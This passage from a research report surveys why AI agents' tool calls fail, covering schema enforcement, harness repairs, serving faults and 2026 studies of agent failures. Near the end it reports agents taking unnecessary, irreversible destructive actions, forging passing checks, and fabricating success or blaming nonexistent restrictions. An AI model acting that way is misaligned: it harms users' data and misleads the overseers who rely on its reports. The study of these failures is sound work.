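| Nothing yet | `{` | An explanation in prose |
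| `{` | `"path"` | `"file_path"`, `}` |
| `"path":` | An opening quotation mark | A number, `[` |
| `"settings` | Almost any text, or a closing quotation mark | An unescaped line break |
| `"edits": [` | `{` | A bare string |
| `"newText": "TIMEOUT = 60"` | `}` | `,` and `]` |
| The edit's closing `}` | `,` to start another edit, or `]` | A second `}` |
| `]` | `}` | Anything else |

(A real token often covers several characters, so the software has to check that all of them fit.)

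Once the model has closed the `newText` string, the mask allows only a closing brace, which makes two of the faults from the earlier example impossible. If the model gives 75% to the brace and 20% to a comma, the mask removes the comma and the brace's probability rises to 100%. The model can't add the invented argument `requireUnique` without a comma, and it can't skip the brace because `]` is also masked.

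### What strict mode can't guarantee

Strict mode guarantees the form of a call but not its content. `"test_settings.py"` is as valid a string as `"settings.py"`, so the edit to the wrong file still goes through. A schema can restrict an argument to a fixed list of values, so a harness could allow only files that exist, but the agent could still pick the wrong one.

A mask on the arguments also doesn't ensure that the agent chooses the right tool, or calls one at all. In a small test by Bölük, Claude Opus lost one game in ten because it replied without making a call. A call cut off by the output limit is still incomplete, even with a mask.

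Strict mode can also replace a visible error with a silent one. An agent that has not yet found the right file may leave out the required `path` argument. Without strict mode, the harness rejects the call and the agent searches for the file. Strict mode forces the model to fill in a path, and a guess may match a real file that is the wrong one, so the call goes through without an error.

Masking can also distort a model's choice between valid answers. Suppose an argument accepts only "append" or "overwrite". Without masking, the model would write "alter" 70% of the time, "overwrite" 20% and "append" 10%, so it favours "overwrite" over "append" by two to one. If the software masks one letter at a time, it allows both "a" and "o" as first letters. The model starts with "a" 80% of the time and must then finish with "append". Real tokens are longer than one letter, so this happens less often.

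Ronacher accepts that constrained decoding can reduce the quality of a model's output. Anthropic also limits how complex tool definitions can be in strict mode and rejects requests that exceed the limit. Ronacher presumes this is why Claude Code doesn't use strict mode.

OpenAI added strict schemas to its API in August 2024. Anthropic followed in 2025, first in beta, as HackerNoon's *Anthropic Moves to Tame LLM Format Friction With Schema-Enforced Responses* describes. Agno announced support for Anthropic's version on 21 November in *Predictable, schema‑enforced Claude responses across sync, async, and streaming* (2025). Anthropic promises in *Structured outputs* that developers who use the feature will need no retries for schema violations.

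Researchers who tested a Claude model in early 2025 and its successor in 2026 may have turned strict mode on in between, which would affect the comparison between generations. The request settings show whether they did, and so do the remaining errors, because a model in strict mode can't leave out a required argument or invent a new one.

### Repairs and retries in the harness

Claude Code repairs many errors besides stray arguments. Ronacher examined its compressed program code and found that the edit tool accepts `old_str` in place of `old_string`, and `path` in place of `file_path`. The harness also converts values of the wrong type and fixes broken Unicode characters. If part of a tool call appears in the agent's visible reply, the harness prompts the model to retry.

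Pi is stricter, but its developers have also changed what counts as an error. Its edit tool used to accept either a single edit or a list of edits, but models mixed the two forms, so the developers dropped the single form to reduce invalid calls. According to Pi's *Changelog* (2026), Pi gained a hook on 29 March 2026 that can rewrite a call's arguments before validation. The edit tool uses this hook to support sessions from before the single form was dropped. A later version of Pi treats a single edit as a list of one where the schema requires a list.

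Some repairs are riskier than others. Dropping an invented `notes` argument loses nothing. But Ronacher also saw `matchCase`, which sounds like an instruction about how to search for the old text. If a harness drops it and runs the call anyway, the edit may replace text that was meant to be left alone, and the log will still show a success.

Retries leave the failed call in the log but usually keep the agent from failing the task because of it. A study that counts failed tasks will therefore show a decline when a harness starts returning clearer error messages, even if the model gets just as many first attempts wrong.

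To tell whether a model makes better calls or the harness repairs more of them, researchers need the text of each call from before the harness changed it. They can then run the same validator on each model's calls. A harness can also log each repair with the tool's name and the kind of fix, which gives a repair rate for each model.

### Faults in the software that serves the model

The serving software sits between the model and the harness. It loads the model, assembles its prompt and converts its output into a reply. A fault in this software can cause errors that look exactly like the model's own.

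*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models as customer-service agents for a bank. The researchers ran the models on their own hardware with Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. In the first round, 79% of the output of Google's Gemma-4 was malformed, and none of the three models solved more than 1% of the tasks.

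Ollama's default context window is 4,096 tokens, and part of that was reserved for the reply, which left about 2,050 tokens for a prompt that was typically about 5,500. Ollama cut off the rest and wrote a warning to its own log, but returned no error to the harness. At every turn, the model lost about two-thirds of its prompt, including the bank's policy and the tool definitions.

When Lim and colleagues raised the limit to 32,768 tokens, the malformed output disappeared, but Gemma-4 still solved only 6.5% of the tasks. It also tended to repeat the same call, a weakness the serving fault had hidden. Of its 92 runs, 82 reached the step limit, and in each of those it repeated an identical call at least five times. In one run it looked up the same customer by name 27 times and did nothing else.

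Another model, IBM's Granite-4.1, returned a reply with no text and no tool call on 49% of the tasks, even after the fix. Lim and colleagues attribute this to unreliable tool calling, but it could also come from serving software that discards output it can't parse. Checking the tokens the model produced would show which explanation is right.

Similar faults affect commercial models. When some replies from Google's models were cut off at the output limit, an earlier version of Pi still treated them as normal tool calls, so it could mistake a truncated call for a complete one. In *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*, Zechner (2025) says that coding harnesses often work badly with self-hosted models, especially for tool calls, and mostly blames the libraries the harnesses use to communicate with them. This was part of the reason Zechner created Pi.

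The best test for a serving fault is to run the same model on another host. Moonshot does this for its Kimi models by checking the accuracy of tool calls across the companies that host them. If error rates differ between hosts running the same weights on the same requests, the difference comes from how the model is served. A simpler check is to compare the number of tokens sent with the number the server reports processing.

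### Improvements that do belong to the model

Most of the earlier comparisons between older and newer models used the same harness for both, which largely rules out harness repairs as the cause of the difference. Strict mode is harder to rule out, but errors that it would have prevented can show that it was off. On AgentEscapeBench, GPT-5.4 left out far fewer required arguments than GPT-5, but both left out some. Neither could have done so in strict mode, so strict mode can't explain the drop.

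The two previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote their edits in the same text format, which Aider reads from an ordinary reply instead of a tool call. Strict tool schemas don't apply to such replies, so the fall in faulty edits also looks like a change in the model. GPT-4.1's clean record on the invoice tasks is harder to attribute, because either a better model or an enforced schema would produce zero errors. Changes in how providers run their models could have contributed to any of these results, but providers publish little about them.

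Training can teach a model to write valid calls, as xLAM-7B's low rate of format errors showed. But training for another purpose can make tool use worse. *The Reasoning Trap*, a 2025 paper, found that models trained to reason better through reinforcement learning made up nonexistent tools more often, even when the training problems were mathematical.

The small DeepSeek reasoning model in ToolScan fits this pattern, since it often invented tools. But ToolScan did not test the same model before its reasoning training, so other differences could be responsible. The comparisons of 2026 models described here don't isolate the effect of reasoning training either, so they can't show whether it still makes leading models invent tools.

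### Newer Claude models and Pi's edit tool

The best-documented example of a newer model getting worse at forming tool calls is one Ronacher reported in July 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 added invented arguments to Pi's edit calls, but none of the older Claude models did.

The fault was hard to reproduce. It appeared in longer sessions where the agent had read several files, diagnosed a problem and then written an edit of several lines, but never when Ronacher just asked a model to edit a file. Ronacher could reproduce it only with transcripts from another user. When Opus 4.8 continued that user's session, about 20% of its attempts failed. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved the failure rate, and in strict mode the failures stopped.

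The 20% figure comes from one session, so it can't be taken as Opus 4.8's general error rate. If the transcript already contained rejected calls, the model may have copied them, as Gumaan's much smaller models did. But the older Claude models did not show the fault. It would not have appeared in a benchmark of single requests.

Ronacher's proposed explanation starts from the flat format of Claude Code's own edit tool, which takes a file path, an old string, a new string and an optional flag to replace every occurrence. Anthropic probably trains its recent models in Claude Code or something very similar. During reinforcement learning there, a model might add a stray argument to an edit. The harness drops the argument, the edit succeeds and the model gets its full reward, so training does little to discourage the mistake.

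The same training may also make the flat shape a strong habit. Ronacher guesses Opus has learned that an edit can have one extra optional argument. Pi's version has no such argument, so the model has no trained name for it and makes up a plausible one each time. That would explain why the failures produced many different names, including `type`, `unique`, `in_file` and `cost`. The stray argument comes right after a long block of replacement text, where the model has to choose between a closing brace and a comma.

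Bölük's explanation of tool-calling supports part of this. In Claude's format, the model can write a simple argument as plain text, but it has to write a list of objects as JSON and escape its special characters. Bölük argues that reinforcement learning makes models reliable only with the shapes they practised, mostly flat arguments and ordinary schemas. To illustrate this, Bölük had models find a five-digit code using several tool designs. Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, won only 7 of 10 games with a design that packed each position and digit into a single number. Ten games are too few to rank the designs, and the test doesn't show how the models were trained.

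The hypothesis's central premise is only an inference from how Claude Code behaves, because Anthropic does not publish its training environments. Ronacher also recalls that Opus 4.5 adapted exceptionally well to unfamiliar edit tools when it launched, even though Claude Code was already in wide use. The hypothesis therefore holds only if Anthropic has since trained more heavily in that harness, or in a more forgiving version of it.

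Ronacher tested all of OpenAI's Codex models except 5.6, and none showed the fault. This may support the hypothesis, since a different company trained them in a different harness, but there is another possible explanation. In OpenAI's published format for its open models, the model marks where the JSON in a tool call begins, which lets the serving software start enforcing JSON at that point. If OpenAI's hosted models work the same way, enforcement could account for some of the difference.

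### Replies, fixes and a weaker second case

Willison (2026), in *4th July 2026*, responded by asking whether harnesses should have a different edit tool for each model family. Each tool's schema would then be closer to what the model was trained on, but models would be harder to compare because they would be using different tools.

Pi's developers chose to enforce tool schemas, at first only as an experimental option. Later in 2026, version 0.86.0 turned on a setting called "strict-prefer" by default for the edit tool and four other built-in tools, according to Pi's *Changelog*. The name suggests that Pi enforces the schema when the provider supports it and otherwise runs without enforcement. Anyone who ran Opus 4.8 in Pi before and after this release would probably see the invented arguments disappear, although Anthropic had not changed the model.

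A second, much weaker example of a newer model doing worse comes from Fronset, which sells a service for routing requests between models. Fronset's *A Newer Model Version Can Be Less Reliable on the First Attempt* reports that 97.8% of first attempts by Claude Sonnet 5.5 were usable without a repair or a retry, compared with 98.5% for the older Sonnet 4.6. With 5,793 and 22,204 attempts respectively, chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But Fronset does not say what the tasks were or how many involved tool calls, so the gap might not reflect the same kind of fault.

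### How to test the training explanation

Anthropic could test Ronacher's hypothesis directly by continuing to train two copies of a partly trained model on the same tasks, one with a harness that silently drops stray arguments and the other with a harness that rejects them. If the hypothesis is right, the first copy will invent more arguments when both are given an unfamiliar edit tool. Outside researchers could run a smaller version of this test with an open model. A positive result there would show that the mechanism can work, but not that it caused the problem in Opus 4.8.

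Other tests need only access to the finished models. One is to change the nesting and the argument names separately:

| | Claude Code's names | Pi's names |
|---|---|---|
| Flat arguments | Familiar in both respects | Unfamiliar names only |
| List of edits | Unfamiliar nesting only | Pi's actual tool |

If the errors appear mainly in the nested version, whatever the names, the difficulty of writing JSON around long text becomes a better explanation. If they appear with unfamiliar names even in the flat version, habit becomes more likely. Researchers could also vary the length of the replacement text, since errors caused by losing track of a long string should become more common as the string grows.

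Adding an optional `replace_all` to each edit in Pi's schema, and changing nothing else, would test Ronacher's guess about the missing optional flag. If the model has learned to supply one extra argument, it should now use `replace_all`, and the invented names should mostly disappear. If it keeps adding `type` and `cost`, the guess is probably wrong.

### A comparison that separates the causes

A reader with access to an older and a newer model from the same developer can separate most of these causes without knowing how either was trained. The test runs each model on a familiar and an unfamiliar schema, with strict mode on and off, for a total of eight combinations. For Claude models, the familiar schema can be Claude Code's flat edit tool, and the unfamiliar one can be Pi's nested edit tool.

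1. Collect about 40 real coding sessions and cut each one off just before an edit. Fresh requests won't do, because Ronacher's fault appeared only in sessions with a history.

2. Remove any malformed calls from the histories so that the models can't copy them. Rewrite the earlier edits to match the schema under test, and treat old reasoning the same way for both models.

3. Have each model continue every session five times in each combination, through the same provider and with the same settings. This gives 200 continuations per combination and 1,600 in total.

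4. Save each reply before the harness touches it. With a commercial model, the earliest version available is the provider's response, which the provider may already have processed. An open model lets the reader save the tokens themselves.

5. Run one strict validator over all the saved calls. Count missing calls separately, along with requests that the provider refused because the schema was too complex.

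6. Run each valid edit on a fresh copy of the files and check whether it makes the intended change.

With 200 continuations, a measured error rate of 20% has a margin of about 5.5 points either way. If none of the 200 contains an error, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. Both ranges should be somewhat wider, because five continuations of one session are not fully independent. Detecting an error that happens once in a thousand calls would take thousands of continuations.

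The pattern of results points to the cause:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| With strict mode off, the newer model makes fewer errors on both schemas | The model writes better calls |
| It makes fewer errors on the familiar schema only | Training on that particular format |
| The models differ only when the newer one alone has strict mode on | Enforcement |
| The saved calls are equally bad, but the harness logs fewer errors for the newer model | Harness repair |
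| The same model's error rate changes from one host to another | A serving fault or setting |

Suppose that with strict mode off, the older model gets 3% of calls wrong on the familiar schema and 4% on the unfamiliar one, while the newer model gets 1% and 15% wrong. Switching to the unfamiliar schema raises the older model's error rate by 1 point and the newer model's by 14. An average over both schemas would show only that the newer model makes more errors, and a test on the familiar schema alone would show that it makes a third as many.

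With strict mode on, all completed calls should pass the validator, so the test needs to measure whether the edits were right. If 15% of the newer model's calls are malformed without strict mode, and strict mode turns nearly all of those into correct edits, the model's problem was only with the format. If many of them become valid calls that edit the wrong text, strict mode has hidden a more serious problem.

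## What the remaining failures consist of

A valid call can still edit the wrong file, look up the wrong customer or carry out a plan that cannot work. Several studies from 2026 examined agents' runs to find out what goes wrong when the calls are valid. They generally found that many failures start with a false belief about the task or the environment, and that agents often fail to notice or repair the resulting errors. The reported proportions differ, largely because the studies categorize failures differently.

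### Marking mistakes in 2,518 runs

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, examined 2,518 agent runs and built a benchmark, TRAVERSE, from the annotations. Of these runs, 1,851 came from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, 565 from SWE-bench and its variants, and 102 from BixBench, which tests biological data analysis.

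Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. A step counted as a mistake if the agent committed to a decision that was wrong given the evidence it had at the time and that led away from a solution. Just opening a file or listing a directory never counted. The annotators agreed well on whether a run contained a mistake (a kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and on which step it was (0.73). For the BixBench runs, they also saw suggestions from a language model, which may have raised agreement there.

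Rahman and colleagues also used existing datasets to label every step in the software and command-line runs as correct or incorrect. An LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then sorted the 6,967 incorrect steps into 88 categories in ten families. It also classed each step as a root fault (a fresh error) or a cascade (a consequence of an earlier mistake).

The judge did not decide which steps were mistakes. This is an advantage, because language models are poor at finding them. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in failed runs. None picked the exact step in more than 26.8% of software runs or 32.3% of command-line runs.

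Sorting mistakes that people have already marked is more reliable, but only at a coarse level. When Gemini 3.5 Flash sorted the same mistakes, its agreement with the first judge was 0.66 on the family of each mistake, 0.64 on whether it was a root or a cascade, and only 0.30 on its exact category. Both judges are Google models, so some of their agreement may come from shared errors. The finding that a flawed strategy is the most common single mistake is weak because it depends on the exact categories.

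The software and command-line runs came from five models released in 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The failure analysis pools results from all five, so it cannot show whether the mix of mistakes changes from one generation to the next.

### Why a visible error is often a symptom

A run described by Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, shows how a wrong belief produces errors that look like slips. An agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create the directory `/srv/shared`. It put `sudo`, which requests administrator rights, in front of its command, and the system replied that it had no program of that name. The agent concluded that it lacked permission. It then ran this:

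```
mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research
```

The shell runs the part after `&&` only if the part before it succeeds, so when the same `sudo: not found` message came back, the directory now existed. The agent took the message as more evidence that it was locked out, and eventually set the right permissions on a directory in the wrong place. A log of failed commands would show several `sudo` errors, but the run failed because the agent had misunderstood the first one.

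Rahman and colleagues find this pattern on a large scale. The last column below combines the other two to estimate each family's share of all root faults.

| Family | Share of all mistakes | Root faults within the family | Share of all root faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 45.1% | 35% | 35% |
| Planning | 24.0% | 46% | 24% |
| Reasoning | 10.8% | 69% | 16% |
| Tools and environment | 6.9% | 75% | 11% |
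| Self-monitoring | 4.3% | 19% | 2% |
| Five smaller families | 9.0% | 57% | 11% |

Only 35% of action faults are root faults, compared with 69% of reasoning faults. Action faults are the most common overall, but they account for 24% of the first mistakes in each run, while reasoning and planning account for 46%. Rahman and colleagues conclude that reasoning and planning errors start failures, and that action faults are mostly symptoms.

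However, agents still make many new errors in their actions. Most action faults in a log have an earlier cause, but the action family is so large that it still accounts for about 35% of the root faults, more than any other family.

"Action fault" is also broader than "execution error". The family includes broken syntax and wrong arguments, but also choosing an unsuitable tool and repeating a command that has already failed. Readers can separate these only by using the exact categories, on which the two judges often disagreed.

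### How one error leads to another

In software tasks, agents got 3.0% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In command-line tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. If each step depended only on the one before it, a streak of errors would last an average of about 1.7 steps in software tasks (1 / (1 − 0.404)) and 2.4 in command-line tasks.

Clustering alone does not prove that one error causes the next, because some runs are harder than others. More than half of the command-line runs contain no marked mistake. If mistakes were scattered at random among the remaining runs, a step would be wrong roughly 23% of the time after a mistake and 9% after a correct step. The observed gap is much wider, so this difference between runs explains only part of it. The running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, which planted errors in a model's history, is better evidence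 that mistakes can cause more mistakes.

Root faults also make up a smaller share of mistakes as a run goes on, falling from 58% in the first third to 39% in the last. Someone who reads only the end of a failed run, as the judge did in SWE-Bench Pro, will therefore see mostly the consequences of earlier mistakes.

After a first mistake, agents failed to solve the task in 69.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never acknowledged the mistake in their later reasoning. Noticing it made little difference. In software tasks, agents recovered in 76% of runs whether or not they noticed the mistake. In command-line tasks, they recovered in 18% of runs when they noticed it and 16% when they did not. Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap between the two kinds of task to feedback, since a failing test can reveal an error that a coding agent missed in its reasoning. Differences in difficulty could also contribute.

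### Failed runs that end on a correct step

In 84.1% of failed software and command-line runs, the final step was annotated as correct. Rahman and colleagues call these failures silent because the end of the run gives no sign that anything went wrong.

The definition raises the figure because it automatically counts a failed run as silent if no step is marked as a mistake. About 44% of failed runs fit this description, usually because the failure built up gradually. Even among the failed runs that do contain a marked mistake, roughly seven in ten end on a correct step, so a harness that watches for errors at the end of a run will miss most failures.

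Zhao and colleagues describe a silent failure that lasted for most of a run. GPT-5 had to find a code repository, move into its folder and build a website there. Its command to change folders failed without printing anything, and GPT-5 treated the empty output as success. It then wrote every page in the wrong folder without getting an error message. The problem surfaced at step 23, when a correct command to the version-control program Git failed with an error saying that the folder was not a repository.

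### False premises at the command line

That run is one of 1,794 from Terminal-Bench, of which 1,184 failed. Zhao and colleagues compared seven models in three harnesses on the same 89 tasks. For each failed run, they identified the error that determined the outcome and assigned it a single cause. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, then two people reviewed each run and made the final decision. The reviewers agreed closely, with kappas from 0.78 to 0.94, though reading the same draft may have raised their agreement.

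The right-hand column below shows the closest match among the types of error used here.

| Cause of the decisive error | Share | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| Acted on an unchecked assumption | 30.7% | Mistake of judgement |
| Lacked knowledge of the subject or tool | 24.0% | Mistake of judgement |
| Ignored or forgot a stated requirement | 14.9% | Lost context or purposeful deviation |
| Chose a sound strategy but carried it out badly | 8.8% | Execution error |
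| Met an obstacle in the environment | 8.8% | None |
| Misread a command's output | 4.4% | Slip or mistake of judgement |
| Continued despite contrary evidence | 4.1% | Mistake of judgement |
| Acted before basic checks | 3.7% | Mistake of judgement |
| Other | 0.6% | None |

Only 8.8% of the decisive errors are clearly failures of execution, or about 6 in every 100 attempts. If we also counted every neglected requirement as forgotten and every misreading as a slip, the share would rise to 28%. Zhao and colleagues group the unchecked assumptions, neglected requirements, misreadings, ignored evidence and premature actions as "epistemic" errors, in which the agent had the information it needed but misused it. These make up 57.9% of the decisive errors overall, and between 44% and 80% in each of the 21 combinations of model and harness.

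The median decisive error came at step 7, and the median run lasted 27 steps. By around step 12, half of the failed runs had passed the point after which the annotators saw no successful recovery. The first outward sign of trouble typically came around step 16. The annotators knew how each run ended, so hindsight may have made some early choices look more decisive than they were.

Agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs. Warning signs, such as error messages, appeared at similar rates in successful and failed runs. But agents in successful runs responded to at least one warning before it was too late in 92% of cases, compared with 37% in failed runs.

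These results support those of Rahman and colleagues, but the two studies are not fully independent. Five of the seven models are the same, both use Terminal-Bench, and both reuse runs that other researchers had published.

### Stronger models get as far as a patch

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran four models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in the same harness. Three were different sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron 3, and the fourth was Mistral Medium 3.5. A run that ends without editing any file cannot fix a bug, so the share of failed runs with no edits shows how often a model failed before attempting a fix.

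| Model | Tasks solved | Runs with no edit | No edit, as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 30B | 25.2% | 27.8% | 37% |
| Nemotron 3 120B | 44.0% | 24.4% | 44% |
| Nemotron 3 550B | 65.8% | 2.4% | 7% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% | 1.2% | 4% |

The two strongest models almost always changed some code, so at least 93% of their failures produced a patch that did not work. Both models also usually found the correct file. Only 16% of Mistral's unsolved runs never reached it, so most of the others failed between finding the file and writing a correct fix.

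The smallest model still made basic tool-calling errors when its tools changed. Fan and colleagues removed the special tools for reading, searching and editing files, leaving only a command line for that work. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of the smallest model's runs then ended after it had called tools that no longer existed. The 550B model solved more tasks without the special tools than with them. These results compare models of different sizes, so they do not show how successive generations differ.

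### Skipped tools and ignored answers

Some failures occur because the agent never calls a tool, or calls it and ignores the result. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 750 questions that required a tool, in fields such as finance, medicine and law. Each tool returned a value that contradicted what the model had probably learned in training. For example, if a model learned that a company's share price was about $180 and the tool returns $412, an answer near $180 suggests that the model relied on its training.

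A rule-based program and two LLM judges classified each response by majority vote. These are the failure rates for six of the models:

| Model | Made no valid call | Ignored the result | Invented extra details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12.1% | 4.4% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 19.9% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
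| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% |

Every model except Meta's Llama models ignored the tool's result in fewer than 6% of cases. Making no valid call was much more common, but that label covers both answering from memory, which is a poor decision, and writing a malformed call, which is an execution error. Two other models made no valid calls at all, yet sometimes worded their answers as if a tool had supplied the figures.

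The two Qwen models offer a rough comparison between generations. The newer one ignored results much less often, but it more often failed to make a valid call, and its overall score was slightly lower. Each question allowed only one attempt at a call, so these rates don't show how often an agent would correct itself in a longer run.

How a tool reports a failure also affects what the model does next. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) set up tests in which every call was valid but no tool returned a usable value. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, misrepresented what had happened in 14.1% of its answers, either by stating a value that the tool had not supplied or by blaming a restriction that did not exist.

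None of the answers did this when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% did when the tool reported success and had replaced the value with "[REDACTED]", sometimes by giving the placeholder as the answer. The overall rate fell from 14.1% to 0.87% when the model had to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had worked. A harness that hides errors to keep a run going can therefore cause a worse problem than a stopped run.

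### Valid calls that leave the wrong records

An agent can also finish a conversation politely and leave a customer's order in the wrong state. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with ThinkingBox, a set of simulated business systems developed at Microsoft. Its 507 tasks include refunds, hotel bookings and insurance claims. After each run, a program checks whether the database contains every required change and no others.

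The researchers report that many failed runs ended cleanly after valid changes to the database. Yet when they gave each failed run one dominant label, "wrong state update" averaged only 10.3% of failures. "Tool usage" averaged 79.9%. Multiplying these shares by each model's failure rate gives the number of failures per 100 attempts:

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Failures labelled "tool usage" | Failures labelled "wrong state update" |
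|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 19.3% | 54 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 31 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 33 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 40 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 53 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 32 | 1 |

The "tool usage" label mainly covers agents that did not recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search. Even GPT-6 Astra loses 40 attempts in 100 to tool usage, but this does not necessarily contradict the view that execution errors have faded. An agent that searches for a booking under the wrong name and then gives up would probably get this label, even though its call was well formed. Rahman and colleagues would look for the earlier belief that led the agent to use the wrong name.

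The labelling rules rely on visible evidence such as error messages, so a run that hits a tool error and later writes the wrong record could end up under either label. The fall in wrong updates from o3-pro to GPT-6 Astra is large enough to suggest a real improvement, but some of those failures may only have been counted under the other label.

In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) labelled 310 runs in which agents investigated faults in IT systems. Across the three models tested, the strongest predictor of failure was incorrect verification, when an agent declares a problem solved without properly checking. Failed runs by Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the three, averaged 2.6 different problems, compared with 5.3 for gpt-oss-120b.

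The report is inconsistent about how serious incorrect verification is, listing it among both the fatal and the recoverable failures. It also gives no measure of agreement for its labels. In 94% of gpt-oss-120b's runs and 31% of Gemini's, the agent's action did not match its stated reasoning. If the labels are right, this kind of slip was less common in the stronger model but had not disappeared.

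### Better at handling faults, still inconsistent

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, separate two abilities that an ordinary success rate combines. They tested 15 models, released over two years, on general research questions and airline customer service.

The Princeton team measures tolerance of technical faults by making some tool calls time out or return errors, then dividing the success rate under these conditions by the normal one. An agent that drops from 60% to 57% scores 0.95. The team's summary, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, reports that most models score close to the maximum of 1.

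Researchers measure consistency by repeating each task and calculating (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. One that succeeds three times in five scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04. Consistency has improved little, and smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones.

Agents tolerated faults well in the fault test, but in ThinkingBox they often failed to recover from tool errors. The difference is probably who caused the problem. An agent can often overcome a timeout by trying again, but if it searched for the wrong customer, trying again won't help unless it works out that the name was wrong. The fault test is therefore good evidence that agents cope with unreliable software, but little evidence of how they cope with their own mistakes.

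ThinkingBox shows how inconsistent models can be by having each one attempt every task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts but solved only 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. Qwen3.8 27B solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once and 10.9% every time, so on more than three-quarters of the tasks it could succeed, but not reliably.

Choosing among several attempts can avoid some of these failures. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model called Scout on their step labels and had it pick the most promising of several attempts at each task. Success on Terminal-Bench rose from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2%, so at least one attempt succeeded on at least 90.2% of the tasks.

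### Destructive actions and invented success

Rahman and colleagues also looked for unsafe actions in every run, including those that solved the task. Their main judge confirmed 65, including 19 overwritten files, 17 deletions of data and 13 destroyed databases. The judge classified all 65 as unnecessary for the task and 75% as irreversible. In 97%, the agent had not acknowledged any risk.

In one case, an agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment, yet the run counted as solved. Step labels would often miss such damage, because 54% of the unsafe actions occurred in steps labelled correct. The labels measure progress towards completing the task, and a destructive shortcut can still make progress.

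The audit is much better evidence that agents take irreversible, destructive actions than of how often they do. The two judges differed more on safety than on anything else. One found such an action in 3 of the solved runs, and the other found one in 14.

Agents also invented successful results. Rahman and colleagues saw some agents write placeholder solutions, simulate a completed run or forge a passing check, mostly in open-ended tasks with no automatic test. Zhao and colleagues found fabricated success in 26% of their failed runs. In 84% of those cases, the fabrication began at or after the point where the run became unrecoverable. Preventing fabrication would therefore make more failures visible but rescue few of the tasks. The label "fabricated success" does not establish whether the agents meant to deceive anyone.

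### The remaining failures, ranked by strength of evidence

The categories overlap too much to add up to 100%. They can be ranked by how well the evidence supports them:

1. Inconsistency on tasks the model can do has the firmest support. ThinkingBox measured it with repeated attempts and automatic checks, without relying on a judge's reading of the run, and its models include some of the strongest from 2026. It describes when agents fail, though, and leaves the cause open.

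2. Mistakes of judgement, especially false assumptions, are the best-supported cause. People marked or confirmed the errors in both of the large step-by-step studies, and epistemic errors were common in every combination of model and harness that Zhao and colleagues tested. Most of these models date from 2025, but OSWorld 2.0 found newer agents acting on outdated information too.

3. Poor checking and recovery appear in almost every study, but their share is unclear. Verification faults are 2.6% of mistakes in the analysis by Rahman and colleagues, while failure to recover from tool problems dominates the ThinkingBox results. A missing check is easy to overlook when the unit of counting is a step that the agent did take.

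4. Neglected requirements caused 14.9% of the decisive errors at the command line, and they were also common in SWE-INTERACT's coding sessions. Neither study separates requirements that the agent had lost from those it still had.

5. Fresh execution errors are a minority of decisive errors, probably between 9% and 28% at the command line. No study gives a reliable breakdown for the leading models of late 2026, and the fine categories needed for one are those on which judges agree least.

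6. Destructive actions and fabricated success certainly occur, but their frequency is the least certain of all. It varies with the judge, the type of task and whether an automatic test would expose a false result.

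## Telling a clumsy error from a purposeful deviation

Zhao and colleagues' category for neglected requirements includes both those that an agent forgot and those that it chose to ignore. Most of the failure breakdowns described so far also don't separate the two. If an agent skips a required check because the check keeps failing, the judge in SWE-Bench Pro can only classify the run as something like a wrong solution or a tool-use failure. These breakdowns therefore can't show whether newer agents make fewer slips but take more deliberate shortcuts.

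### How well raters agree about intent

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted harm only if the agent caused it deliberately. Language models reworded ordinary OSWorld tasks until an agent did something harmful, while other models checked that each request still looked harmless and realistic. If an agent meant to save a file but clicked "Delete" by accident, the study excluded this as a general mistake.

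Three annotators then reviewed 166 runs that an automatic evaluator had flagged as harmful. They asked in turn whether the action had really happened, whether it was harmful, whether the request was benign, and whether the agent had planned the action deliberately. By majority vote, 79.5% of the runs passed all four checks. The annotators agreed only moderately on the overall verdict (kappa = 0.453), but they were unanimous on deliberate planning in 99.0% of cases.

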